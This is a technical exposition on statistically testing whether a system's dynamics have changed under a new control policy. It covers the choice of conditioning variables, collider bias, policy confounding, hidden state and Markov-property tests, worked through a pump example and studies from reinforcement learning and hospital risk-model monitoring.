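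Nguyen and Huynh use short test movements, each aimed at one motor, and compare the response with those expected from a healthy motor and a weakened one. Their method found 75 percent of the dormant faults in a simulated running robot, compared with 8.5 percent for randomly chosen test movements. In a simulated humanoid it found only 16.5 percent, fewer than some competing methods. All of these trials included a fault, so the detection rates do not measure how often each method would raise a false alarm on a healthy robot.

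### Reporting a test that does not reject

If a test does not reject, the analyst should list the state-action pairs it covered and the smallest change it would probably have found in each. Suppose each policy visited "ok" 1,000 times, and the old policy ran the pump hard on 20 percent of those visits and the new one on 80 percent. Both policies always ran a worn pump gently. For each pair, the table shows the smallest change that a separate chi-square test at the 5 percent level would detect with about 80 percent probability.

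| State and action | Old steps | New steps | Old rate | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ok", gentle | 800 | 200 | Wear 0.05 | Rise to 0.11 |
| "Ok", hard | 200 | 800 | Wear 0.20 | Rise to 0.30 |
| "Worn", gentle | 160 | 340 | Repair 0.50 | Fall to 0.37 |
| "Worn", hard | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None |

The analyst can say that the test would probably have detected a doubling of wear after gentle running but could easily have missed a rise from 0.05 to 0.07. She can say nothing about running a worn pump hard, and a general statement that "the dynamics have not changed" would hide that gap. If the states were continuous, she would list regions of states and actions instead of single pairs.

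She should also give a confidence interval for each difference, since the table only shows the test's power before the results are seen. In the earlier comparison of 200 old and 800 new hard steps, the wear rates were 0.20 and 0.26 and the test did not reject. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −0.003 to 0.123, so the data are compatible with both no change and a rise of 12 percentage points.

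When a monitor has raised no alarm, the expected delay helps show how strongly that counts against a change. After 100 visits to "ok" with 20 percent hard running, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence against a rise from 0.20 to 0.30, because the alarm would take about 817 visits on average. After several thousand visits, it is much stronger evidence, but only against changes of about that size or larger in hard running from "ok".

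## Choosing the conditioning variables

A real pump's log may have forty columns, including bearing temperature, load, serial number, electricity price and inspection results. Before running any test, the analyst has to choose the *conditioning set*, the variables she holds fixed when she compares next states across regimes. Assume every variable in question is in the log or could be added. She can still go wrong by leaving out a cause of the next state, adding variables that have no effect on it, or conditioning on something that happens after the next state.

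### Leaving out a recorded cause

Suppose hard running wears out an "ok" pump with probability 0.10 if the bearing is cool when the step begins and 0.30 if it is hot. Under the old policy, 80 percent of hard running is on cool pumps, and under the new policy only 20 percent is. An analyst who conditions on the action but not on the temperature compares a wear rate of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 with one of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.26. With 500 hard steps in each regime, the chi-square statistic is 22.5, above the 3.84 needed to reject. But the pump has not changed, and the rates would agree if she compared cool and hot pumps separately.

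For an omitted variable x, the rate she compares is

P_e(s' | s, a) = Σ_x P_e(x | s, a) × P(s' | s, a, x).

Leaving out a variable can cause a false alarm only if the variable affects the next state even when the state and action are known, and its distribution given the state and action differs between regimes. If mains voltage affects wear but fluctuates in the same way under both policies, she can safely leave it out.

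Running the pump hard heats the bearing, so a policy that does this more often will begin more steps with a hot bearing, even if its software has no temperature input. The test therefore needs to condition on more than the controller's inputs.

The same omission can hide a real change. If a new lubricant had cut the two wear rates to 0.06 and 0.16 when the new policy took effect, the combined rate would have been 0.14 in both regimes, and the test would have missed a large improvement.

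### Adding variables that do not matter

Conditioning on every column by default can reduce the test's power, because each extra variable divides the rows into smaller groups. Suppose wear after hard running rises from 0.20 to 0.28, with 500 hard steps in each regime. A single chi-square test detects this with about 84 percent probability. If the analyst also splits the rows evenly among the 20 technicians on shift and adds up the 20 statistics, the power falls to about 35 percent. The evidence is the same, but the threshold for rejection must now allow for chance differences in 20 groups instead of one.

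Conditioning on a variable that a policy uses can do more damage, because it can remove the overlap between regimes. Suppose the old controller runs the pump hard only when electricity is cheap, and the new one only when it is expensive. If the analyst conditions on both price and action, she cannot match any step where the pump runs hard under one controller with a step under the other. Price does not wear out bearings, so she should leave it out. She should include anything linked to price that affects wear, such as temperature, since electricity is cheap at night, when it is cold.

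*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a smaller set of conditioning variables can reduce the data needed. Its simplest simulated system has three state variables, each a whole number from −10 to 10 that depends only on its own previous value. Conditioning on the full state gives 21³ = 9,261 cases to estimate, while conditioning on only the relevant variable gives 21. With the smaller set, the estimate of one transition probability quickly settled near its true value of 0.02 under all three policies used to collect data. With the full set and few samples, the estimate was different for each policy, although the system was the same.

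A similar pattern appeared in predictions of the knee joint of a simulated humanoid. The model did better without the inputs that were probably unrelated to the knee than with all the inputs. It did worst without the inputs that probably mattered.

### Conditioning on something that happens afterwards

Suppose a step of hard running wears out a pump with probability 0.20 under both the old and new policies, and a crew inspects some pumps after the step. Under the old policy, the crew inspects half of all pumps at random. Under the new policy, it inspects 90 percent of worn pumps and 10 percent of sound ones. The table shows 1,000 steps of hard running under each policy.

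| | Worn, all pumps | Worn, inspected | Worn, not inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| New policy | 200 of 1,000 | 180 of 260 | 20 of 740 |

Among inspected pumps, the worn share rises from 0.20 to about 0.69, with a chi-square statistic of about 178, even though the kernel is fixed. Both the pump's condition and the policy influence which pumps are inspected, which makes inspection a *collider*, a common effect of two variables. Two independent variables usually become dependent once an analyst conditions on their common effect.

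Conditioning on later variables can also hide changes. If the crew writes a repair ticket for every worn pump and no others, then in both regimes every pump with a ticket is worn and every pump without one is sound, so a test that conditions on the ticket cannot detect any change in wear.

An analyst may unintentionally condition on inspection, because the log may contain results only for inspected pumps. Medical researchers have long called this kind of selective recording *verification bias*. As Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, the result of a diagnostic test can affect whether a patient has a biopsy, so patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not typical of everyone tested. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that hospitals using an automated judge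 to screen a clinical system's outputs include both accepted and rejected outputs in the samples that monitors examine.

Selection is harmless if it depends only on the state and action. If the crew inspected every pump that had run hard and no others, the inspected pumps would fairly represent pumps that run hard. A biased rule also causes no false alarm if it is equally biased in both regimes, since the worn share among inspected pumps would then be 0.69 before and after. Otherwise the analyst needs to correct the counts by dividing by the inspection rates. Dividing the 180 worn pumps by 0.9 and the 80 sound ones by 0.1 recovers the true counts of 200 and 800, but she can rarely know those rates without examining the uninspected pumps. It is simpler to inspect a random sample and use only that sample for the test.

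### When a policy makes a variable look unnecessary

Variables chosen because they improve predictions in the old log may not be enough under a new policy. Under one policy, a few variables can be enough to predict what happens next only because that policy never visits the situations where the others matter. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*.

The main example is a maze with two possible goals. A learning program, or agent, sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour. It always sees its location, but it sees the signal only once and has to remember it. Reaching the correct goal adds 1 point, reaching the wrong one subtracts 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. A trained agent takes an upper route after one signal and a lower route after the other. From then on its location reveals the signal, so it can forget the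 signal and still choose correctly.

Suau and colleagues call a set of variables *Markov* if, for every state and action, it is enough to predict the reward and its own next values. A set is *π-Markov* if this holds for the states and actions that occur under policy π. Location alone is π-Markov for the trained agent after the first step. To define confounding, they compare seeing a value with setting it by hand. A representation φ, meaning a chosen set of variables, is confounded by the policy if, for some state and action,

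P^π(φ' | φ, a) ≠ P^π(φ' | do(φ), a),

or if the same comparison fails for the reward. Here do(φ) means placing the system in any state with those values, including states the policy never visits. An agent that walks to the green goal under the trained policy always earns 1 point, but an agent that someone places there may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal. They prove that if a policy makes it possible to drop variables from a minimal Markov set, the reduced set is confounded by that policy.

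A superfluous variable can replace a necessary one. If an agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, a clock predicts its position perfectly. The clock alone then forms a π-Markov set, but it is useless once the route varies.

The agents trained in the ordinary maze and were tested in a version where ice pushed them from one route to the other. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's data, at first improved in both versions, but its score on the icy version then fell as it settled on its preferred routes. The cause was checked by switching the signal in the agent's memory. After 10,000 training steps, the switch strongly affected the agent's choice near the goal, but later in training it affected only the choice at the start.

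The DQN algorithm, which learns from a store of past transitions, did well in both versions when the store held 100,000 transitions. When it held only the latest 10,000, the score on the icy version fell because recent policies had filled the store with the same few routes. Replacing 20 percent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. These are small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues do not measure how common the problem is in realistic systems.

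The same mistake can happen with the pump. Suppose the old controller always ran cool pumps hard and hot pumps gently. In its log, the temperature can be inferred from the action, so adding temperature does not improve any prediction. An analyst who drops it will see wear after hard running rise from 0.10 to 0.26 when the new policy starts running hot pumps hard. If she keeps it, she can compare hard running on cool pumps under both policies, and she will find that the old log has no hard steps on hot pumps. Logs from several earlier policies, or from a period with some random actions, make the mistake less likely.

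### Choosing variables by their invariance

Another approach is to choose the variables by invariant causal prediction, as Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) do in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a *block Markov decision process*, a small underlying state produces a much richer observation, such as a camera image, and each observation identifies the state that produced it. The environments share underlying states, dynamics and rewards but differ in irrelevant parts of the observation, such as the lighting.

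Their theorem shows that the variables that directly determine the reward, together with all their ancestors in the causal graph of the dynamics, form a sufficient set. States with the same values of these variables have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of states that share such values. The ancestors are needed to predict future rewards. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting later rewards also requires their velocities.

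To find the set, the algorithm searches for the parents of the reward, then for the parents of each variable it has found, until it finds no new ones. With n candidate variables, each search uses an error level of α/n. This version assumes linear relationships. In a simulation with three variables, the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value and affected nothing else. The algorithm kept the first two. As the researchers forced the third variable to new values, the errors of a predictor that used all three grew without limit, while a predictor that used only the first two was unaffected.

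The theorem requires any intervention that distinguishes the environments to fall outside the reward's causal ancestors. For example, if the reward depends on wear, and wear depends on temperature and load, the environments may differ in the lighting around the pump but not in how wear, temperature or load evolve. Zhang and colleagues note that the search can still find the right variables when this restriction is violated, but the environments then no longer share one set of dynamics. Tomar and colleagues, who treat each policy as an environment, similarly rule out interventions on the next-state variable. Both papers assume that the dynamics stay fixed, which is what a monitor is supposed to test.

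It is therefore circular to choose variables by invariance and then test invariance on the same data. In the earlier masked change, for example, a search for invariant sets would reject the action and accept the empty set, and an analyst who adopted the empty set would find no change. Choosing on a random half of the rows and testing on the other half would not help, because within each half the overall wear rate is the same in both regimes. The analyst has to choose the set using data from before the suspected change, such as logs from several earlier policies.

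Zhang and colleagues designed a method for images that trains a classifier to predict the environment from a learned representation, and trains the representation to make the classifier fail. If the environments were the periods before and after a possible fault, this training would tend to erase evidence of the fault, so using the representation to test for the fault would be circular.

Zhang and colleagues show that if a variable never varies in the training environments, the data are not enough to determine whether it belongs in the conditioning set. For example, if a valve was open throughout the old logs, determining whether its position matters requires knowledge of the pump.

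### Risk predictions in hospitals

Hospitals use algorithms to predict risks such as a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Doctors then give extra treatment to patients with high predicted risk, which prevents some of the predicted cases. Comparing predictions with outcomes for all patients may therefore make a useful algorithm look like it is failing. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when a hospital can monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment and ignore how doctors chose whom to treat.

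Untreated patients tend to have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks among them changes as doctors come to trust the algorithm more. The researchers therefore condition on the predicted risk and check whether outcomes stay the same among patients with the same prediction. They show that this is valid under either of two assumptions.

One requirement is *conditional exchangeability*. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice of whom to treat must be unrelated to how patients would have fared under standard care. This holds if doctors rely on the prediction alone. If they also consider age, and age affects the outcome, the conditioning set must include age.

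The other is *time-constant selection bias*, which allows doctors to use information that the monitor lacks. Let Y(0) be 1 if the patient would fall ill under standard care and 0 otherwise. For each predicted risk q, the gap

E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, untreated] = h(q)

must stay the same over time. Suppose patients with a prediction of 0.30 do have a risk of 0.30, but the untreated ones among them have a risk of 0.25, because doctors treat those who look worst. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 0.35 and the gap is still 0.05, the risk for the whole group has risen to 0.40. The monitor sees the correct rise of 0.10 from biased data. This works for differences in risk but not for differences in log-odds.

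In one simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unmeasured risk factor when the true risks changed, and power fell by 30 percent. In another, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. Few high-risk patients remained untreated, so detection was greatly delayed when the change mainly affected them.

A prediction is an awkward conditioning variable if the algorithm keeps learning, because a score of 0.30 may describe different patients after each update. Feng and colleagues simulated an unchanging population and set the monitor's false-alarm rate to 10 percent. For a continually retrained logistic regression, the alarm rate was about 10 percent when the monitor tracked risks and 16 percent when it tracked log-odds. For retrained boosted trees, which are more flexible, the rates were 19 and 24 percent. The updated trees were not perfectly calibrated, so these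 alarms reflected changes in the algorithm rather than in the patients. To test whether the patients had changed, an analyst would condition on their recorded characteristics instead of the score. The researchers also warn against using the same patients for retraining and monitoring, because past outcomes would then shape later scores. Conditioning on such a score can make past and present outcomes dependent, as inspection did for the pump.

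One study applied the method to 2,434 surgical patients at a San Francisco hospital, using a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The statistic began climbing in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health. Because the analysis conditioned only on the predicted risk, the alarm could mean either that similar patients had begun to react differently or that the same score now covered a different mix of patients.

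Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared six procedures for monitoring an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. A doctor who sees the prediction can schedule a follow-up appointment. The procedures combine three criteria with two sources of data, ordinary care and randomised follow-up. The predictive values in the table are the shares of "will return" and "will not return" predictions that prove correct. *Positivity*, a form of overlap, means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

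| What the monitor checks | Assumptions with ordinary care | Assumptions with randomised follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Exchangeability, positivity | Positivity |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | Exchangeability, positivity | Positivity |
| Overconfident predictions, given patient variables and treatment | Exchangeability | None |

The check for overconfidence compares each outcome with the prediction for that patient and treatment, so it doesn't require the probability that the patient would receive that treatment. The other two checks divide by that probability, so when the data come from ordinary care, the hospital must first run a separate study to estimate it.

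The simulations covered twelve settings, in which risks shifted by 10 or 20 percentage points for one of the two treatments, in all patients or in a subgroup. The change came at patient 500, and each procedure had a 10 percent false-alarm rate over 4,000 patients. Of the procedures that accounted for the doctors' decisions, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. A naive monitor that ignored those decisions was fastest when risks changed for the whole population, partly because its measure had already dropped when the hospital began using the algorithm, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when risks changed for patients with an appointment, the less common choice in ordinary care, and slowed it when risks changed for those without one.

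The most powerful check can reject because the algorithm was overconfident about some small group from the start, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that anything has changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter outcomes, describes another option, which is to keep a hold-out group that receives standard care whatever the algorithm predicts. The review notes that such groups are difficult to set up.

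### An order of decisions

For a pump or a similar system, an analyst can choose the conditioning set in the following order.

1. Define the outcome and the moment when the step begins. A test of wear needs the causes of wear, while a test of the next temperature may need others.
2. Remove every column whose value the system or its staff determine after the action starts, including averages taken over the step. Check whether results are missing for reasons related to the outcome, and if so, arrange random inspections first.
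3. Include the state, the action and any input to either policy that could affect the outcome. Leave out inputs such as the electricity price that could not.
4. Add other causes that engineers know about, then search for more in data from before the suspected change, preferably from several policies. Keep a plausible cause even if it never varied in those data.
5. Count the rows from each regime for each combination of values. If a plausible cause leaves some combinations without overlap, keep it and report that the test does not cover them. Dropping it would restore the sample size but could bring back the false alarm.
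6. Fix the set before looking at next states from the new regime. If engineers disagree about a variable, name both versions of the set in advance and report both results.

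## Hidden state

Those decisions help only with causes that engineers can log. If a pump has no sensor for the oil on its bearing, an analyst can't use the log to compare pumps with dry bearings only to each other, whichever columns they choose.

### How the policy enters the observed kernel

Let u be the hidden variable and P(s' | s, a, u) the *true kernel*, which stays fixed. From a log without u, the analyst can estimate only the *observed kernel* of each regime e, which is an average of the true one:

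P_e(s' | s, a) = Σ_u P_e(u | s, a) × P(s' | s, a, u).

The same formula applied to a recorded variable that the analyst left out of the test, but here she cannot put the variable back. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P_e(u | s, a) = P_e(u | s) × π_e(a | s, u) / π_e(a | s).

The policy affects these weights in two ways. First, if whoever chooses the action can sense u, as the operator who listens to the pump can, π_e(a | s, u) varies with u. Second, P_e(u | s), the share of visits to state s with each hidden value, can depend on the policy's earlier actions. A new policy can therefore change the observed kernel even if the true kernel stays the same.

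In a separate version of the pump example, hard running wears out a dry pump with probability 0.40 and an oiled one with probability 0.10, but nobody records whether the pump is oiled.

| | Share dry | Wear if oiled | Wear if dry | Observed wear after hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, before | 20% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| False alarm, after | 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Masked change, before | 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
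| Masked change, after | 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the false alarm, the observed rate rises from 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. With 500 hard steps in each regime, the chi-square statistic is about 21, so the test rejects the hypothesis of fixed dynamics even though the pump is the same. The same thing happened when the analyst left out the bearing temperature. In the masked change, the risk for oiled pumps more than doubles, but fewer pumps are dry, so she would not detect the change.

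A change of policy is enough to produce these shares. Suppose each hard step dries out an oiled pump with probability 0.25, gentle steps never do, and an automatic oiler restores a dry pump with probability 0.10 at every step. A crew repairs any wear at once without touching the oil, so every step starts from "ok". If the policy runs the pump hard a share p of the time, the long-run share of dry pumps is

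0.25p / (0.25p + 0.10).

This is 20 percent under the old policy, which runs the pump hard 10 percent of the time, and 60 percent under the new policy, which runs it hard 60 percent of the time. Neither controller senses the oil.

### Memoryless and persistent hidden variables

Some hidden variables do no harm. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, separates those that take a fresh, independent value at every step from those that persist. With a fresh value from a fixed distribution p(u), the share P_e(u | s) equals p(u) in every regime. If the actions also ignore u, the observed kernel is

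P(s' | s, a) = Σ_u p(u) × P(s' | s, a, u).

The observed transitions then don't depend on the policy, so the invariance hypothesis still holds. Bruns-Smith's example of a memoryless variable is an oil price shock to a central bank's economy, since earthquakes in oil fields, which can cause such shocks, are plausibly independent from one quarter to the next. Hidden variables in medicine usually persist. For example, a patient's economic status, which medical records may omit, seldom changes between hospital visits.

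Observed transition rates can change with the policy even when the hidden state is drawn afresh at each step. Suppose that half of all steps begin with a dry pump, independently of the past, and that an operator who can hear the difference runs oiled pumps hard 80 percent of the time and dry ones 20 percent. Only a fifth of his hard steps are then on dry pumps, and the observed wear rate on hard steps is 0.16. If a controller that cannot detect the difference replaces him and runs pumps hard at random half the time, half of its hard steps will be on dry pumps, and the observed rate will rise to 0.25.

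Randomising the actions is not enough either. In Bruns-Smith's simplest case of persistence, the hidden variable never changes. For example, half the pumps in a fleet might have a blocked oil line that leaves them permanently dry. Gentle running wears out any pump with probability 0.05, and worn pumps leave the fleet. Both policies choose actions at random, but the old one runs pumps hard 10 percent of the time and the new one 60 percent. At the first step, the chance of wear after hard running is 0.25 under both policies. After ten steps, 42 percent of the surviving pumps are dry under the old policy but only 10 percent under the new one, because the new policy removes dry pumps faster. The chance of wear after hard running is then about 0.23 under the old policy and 0.13 under the new one. The observed kernel has drifted by different amounts under the two policies because a pump that is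 still "ok" after much hard running is probably an oiled one.

### Models built on partial views

A world model has the same weakness if it leaves out something the policy could see. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The model predicts the reward from the starting point and the two actions, but its inputs don't include the kind of bear.

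If the agent that produced the training data mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, the model learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns nearly 1. An agent that hugged every bear it met would average only 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner that relies on the model chooses the forest, even though the best policy there averages only 0.5. The paper notes that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

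Their remedy is to condition the model on some quantity z that lies between what the agent knows and what it does, such as the probability of hard running that a pump controller computes before it draws an action. Given z, the action carries no further information about what the controller saw. Averaging the predictions over the distribution of z then gives the effect of an action chosen independently of the hidden context:

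P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) × P(y | z, a).

Engineers can record z for software they control, but not for an operator's hunch. The adjustment also doesn't solve the drying pump problem, because the actions there already don't depend on the oil, and the share of dry pumps is what changes.

Engineers can create hidden state by compressing a complete record. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which every transition is certain until someone merges some of the states into groups. Given only the current group, one action then leads to a particular group with probability 0.5, but the probability is 1 if the previous group and action are also known.

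### Adding history to the state

That example suggests treating recent states and actions as part of the current state. In principle, this remedy can work completely. Let h be the whole log so far, and suppose the policy chooses each action a from the log alone. The action probabilities are then the same for every possible hidden past, so they cancel when the analyst uses Bayes' rule to compute P(u | h, a), the distribution of the hidden variable u. If u also started from the same distribution in both regimes, the distribution of the next state given the whole history is the same under both policies.

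A short history of observations can sometimes make up for hidden state. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) trained a program to balance a pole on a cart with both velocities hidden. The program scored 43 out of 500 from the current observation alone and 500 when the two previous observations were added, because the velocities can be estimated from successive positions.

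Oil is harder to infer. When one hard step of the drying pump directly follows another and the earlier one caused wear, the pump is more likely to be dry, and the chance of wear is 0.27 under the old policy and 0.34 under the new one. If the earlier step caused no wear, the chances are 0.20 and 0.27. Matching on one earlier step shrinks the gap between the policies from 0.12 to 0.07. Gentle steps help even less if wear after them does not depend on the oil. After ten gentle steps in a row, 35 percent of the original difference in the share of dry pumps remains. A ten-step history already has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of actions and outcomes, which leaves almost no overlap.

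Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, reduce the number of cases by merging all histories that give the same predictions about the future. The number of groups is finite when actions and observations are discrete and the process depends only on its last k steps, but it can be infinite otherwise. They train a neural network to find the groups, and their theory assumes that the policy and environment together produce a stationary process. A log that spans a policy change does not meet that assumption, so the groups have to be learned from data within one regime.

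### Testing the Markov property

How much history is enough? Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a test of whether the past still helps to predict the next state once the current state and action are known. Write X_t for the pair (S_t, A_t). If the recorded state is complete, then for any functions f and h and any gap q = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the average of

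{f(S_{t+q+1}) − E[f(S_{t+q+1}) | X_{t+q}]} × {h(X_{t−1}) − E[h(X_{t−1}) | X_t]}

is zero. The first factor is the error of a forecast. The second is the part of an earlier row that the row after it does not reveal. If the two are correlated, the past contains information that the current state lacks.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the trajectories into groups. On all but one group, train a forward learner for the first expectation and a backward learner for the second.
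2. Compute the products on the group left out, rotate the groups and average.
3. Repeat for many gaps and many choices of f and h. Shi and colleagues use 100 random pairs of waves (sines and cosines), because the averages of all such waves determine a distribution.
4. Reject if the largest scaled average exceeds a threshold from a bootstrap.

As with the generalised covariance measure, bias arises only where both learners are wrong. The analyst chooses a length of history by running the test with the last measurement as the state, then the last two, and so on, stopping at the first length that the test does not reject. If the test rejects even very long histories, she concludes that the state is only partly observable.

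Shi and colleagues applied this to six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks. The state was the past hour's blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours at the 1 percent level. A policy learned with four hours also had the best estimated value of the ten lengths they tried, −53 compared with −91 for one hour. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports that a later test by Zhou and colleagues gave p-values of 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 on the same data. The later test also selects four hours at the 5 percent level, but at the original 1 percent level it would have selected three hours or fewer. Shi considers it more reliable because the earlier test sometimes raises too many false alarms.

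In a second experiment, a tiger sits behind one of two doors for the whole game, and a player who listens hears the correct side 70 percent of the time. With the false-alarm rate set at 10 percent, the test detected the hidden state in well over half of the simulations in almost every setting. Power fell as the history grew longer, probably because several noisy reports together nearly reveal where the tiger is. With the tiger's location added to the state, the false-alarm rate was close to the chosen level.

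The test for hidden state assumes one kernel throughout the log, which is the main difficulty for someone monitoring dynamics. If the kernel changes halfway, earlier rows help to show which half a row comes from, so the test can reject even though the state is complete. Since the invariance test assumes a complete state, each test relies on the assumption that the other checks. The test for hidden state also assumes one fixed policy that uses only the current state. An analyst should therefore run it separately within each regime, although slow drift within a regime can still look like hidden state.

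Data can pass the test even when the comparison between regimes is misleading. With the listening operator and fresh oil at every step, the past never helps to predict the next state, so the test has nothing to detect. But the observed rate jumps from 0.16 to 0.25 when the controller replaces the operator. Shi adds that the test checks a weak form of conditional independence, and that it misses some kinds of dependence because they leave all its averages at zero.

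The result also depends on the policy that collected the data. Mysore's score measures how much earlier observations reduce the prediction error that remains after a model has used the current observation and action. For the pole with hidden velocities, the score was 0.42 under a trained policy and 0.002 under a random one, although the same information was missing in both cases. The score is a rough guide because it has no guaranteed error rate, and it fell instead of rising in 8 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm when Mysore made the added noise more persistent. A trained policy can also make hidden state harder to detect. In the maze of Suau and colleagues, the trained agent's habits made its location look sufficient, so a test on its log could miss the hidden state. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with empirical evidence of such habits.

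### Testing for hidden confounding across sites

The listening operator is a case of *hidden confounding*, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the action and the outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, show how to detect it with data from many sites. Take two rows, i and j, from the same site, with different pumps. Their test checks whether

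A_j ⊥ S'_i | (A_i, S_i, S_j).

Without confounding, the action in row j is evidence about how that site chooses actions, but not about whether the pump in row i will wear out once we know that pump's state and action. But if operators avoid running dry pumps hard, seeing a pump run hard in row j is evidence that the site's pumps are well oiled, which makes wear in row i less likely.

The test allows the outcome mechanism to differ between sites, so not every difference in dynamics counts as evidence of confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe demonstrated this by simulating 500 sites, with 100 rows from each, where there was no confounding but the outcome mechanism varied from site to site. As this variation grew, a direct test of whether the outcome was independent of the site, given the action, gave more false alarms, while their test kept its false alarm rate within the 5 percent limit.

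In return, the test assumes that the mechanisms for actions, outcomes and hidden variables vary independently across sites. That would be false if engineers chose gentler policies at sites with fragile pumps. The drying pump also violates this assumption, because sites that more often run their pumps hard have more dry ones. The test could then reject its null hypothesis even though no controller senses the oil. It also assumes that rows within a site are independent, so consecutive rows from one log are unsuitable.

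The test also cannot detect confounding if all sites choose actions in the same way and the hidden variable has the same distribution at each site. Its effective sample size is the number of sites. Repeating the test on different pairs of rows and combining the p-values raised its power considerably, but one pump before and after a changeover supplies only two "sites", which is far too few. In simulations based on records of American twin births, conditioning on more recorded variables reduced the test's power. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) builds on the same observation that hidden confounding can make mechanisms appear dependent.

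### Testing invariance under a different policy

Sometimes the controller reacts to a sensor that measures the hidden variable, rather than to the variable itself. Suppose again that half of all steps begin with a dry pump, independently of the past. An oil sensor is right 90 percent of the time, and the controller runs the pump hard 20 percent of the time when the sensor reads "dry" and 80 percent when it reads "oiled". Then a fault makes the readings random, while the policy and the pump stay the same.

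| Hard steps compared | Wear before the fault | Wear after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Sensor reads "dry" | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Sensor reads "oiled" | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Resampled to imitate a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Leaving out the reading gives a false alarm, and so does conditioning on it. The comparison in the last row works because it removes the link between reading and action. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, draw rows from the log with weights

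π_test(a | x_C) / π_0(a | x),

where π_0 is the policy that ran, x contains everything it used, and π_test uses only a chosen subset C. Here the test policy is a coin toss, so hard steps with a "dry" reading get weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and those with an "oiled" reading get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The analyst then fits one regression to the resampled rows and compares the prediction errors across regimes, as in invariant causal prediction.

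In simulations with between 1,000 and 81,000 rows, the test usually accepted the only invariant set and accepted the others less often as the data grew. Saengkyongam and colleagues also applied their framework to doses of the blood thinner warfarin, treating the continent as the regime and unrecorded genetic factors as the hidden variables.

The method needs the probability of every action, or a good estimate of it, and every action must have some chance of occurring. The actions must also depend only on recorded variables, so the method can't be used with the listening operator. In the paper, each round is drawn independently of the last. Reweighting a single step would not help with the drying pump, because earlier steps have already changed how many pumps are dry. The paper's version compares only average errors, so it can miss a change that makes wear more erratic.

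They also assume that the outcome mechanism never changes once the hidden variables are included, and they discard sets of variables for which the test rejects. A monitor could use the same calculation to look for a changed mechanism, but the test would also reject if the share of dry pumps shifted.

### Two explanations for the same log

Without assumptions of this kind, the problem has no solution. Any two observed kernels, P₁ before a date and P₂ after it, have at least two explanations. One is that the world has no hidden state and its kernel changed. Another is that the world has a hidden switch u, which was at 1 before the date and at 2 after it, and a fixed kernel P(s' | s, a, u) = P_u(s' | s, a). The two explanations assign the same probability to any given log, so no test of the recorded states and actions can favour one over the other. An unchanged observed kernel is just as ambiguous,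 since the world may have stayed fixed or, as with the oiled pumps, a shift in the hidden variable may have offset a change in the dynamics.

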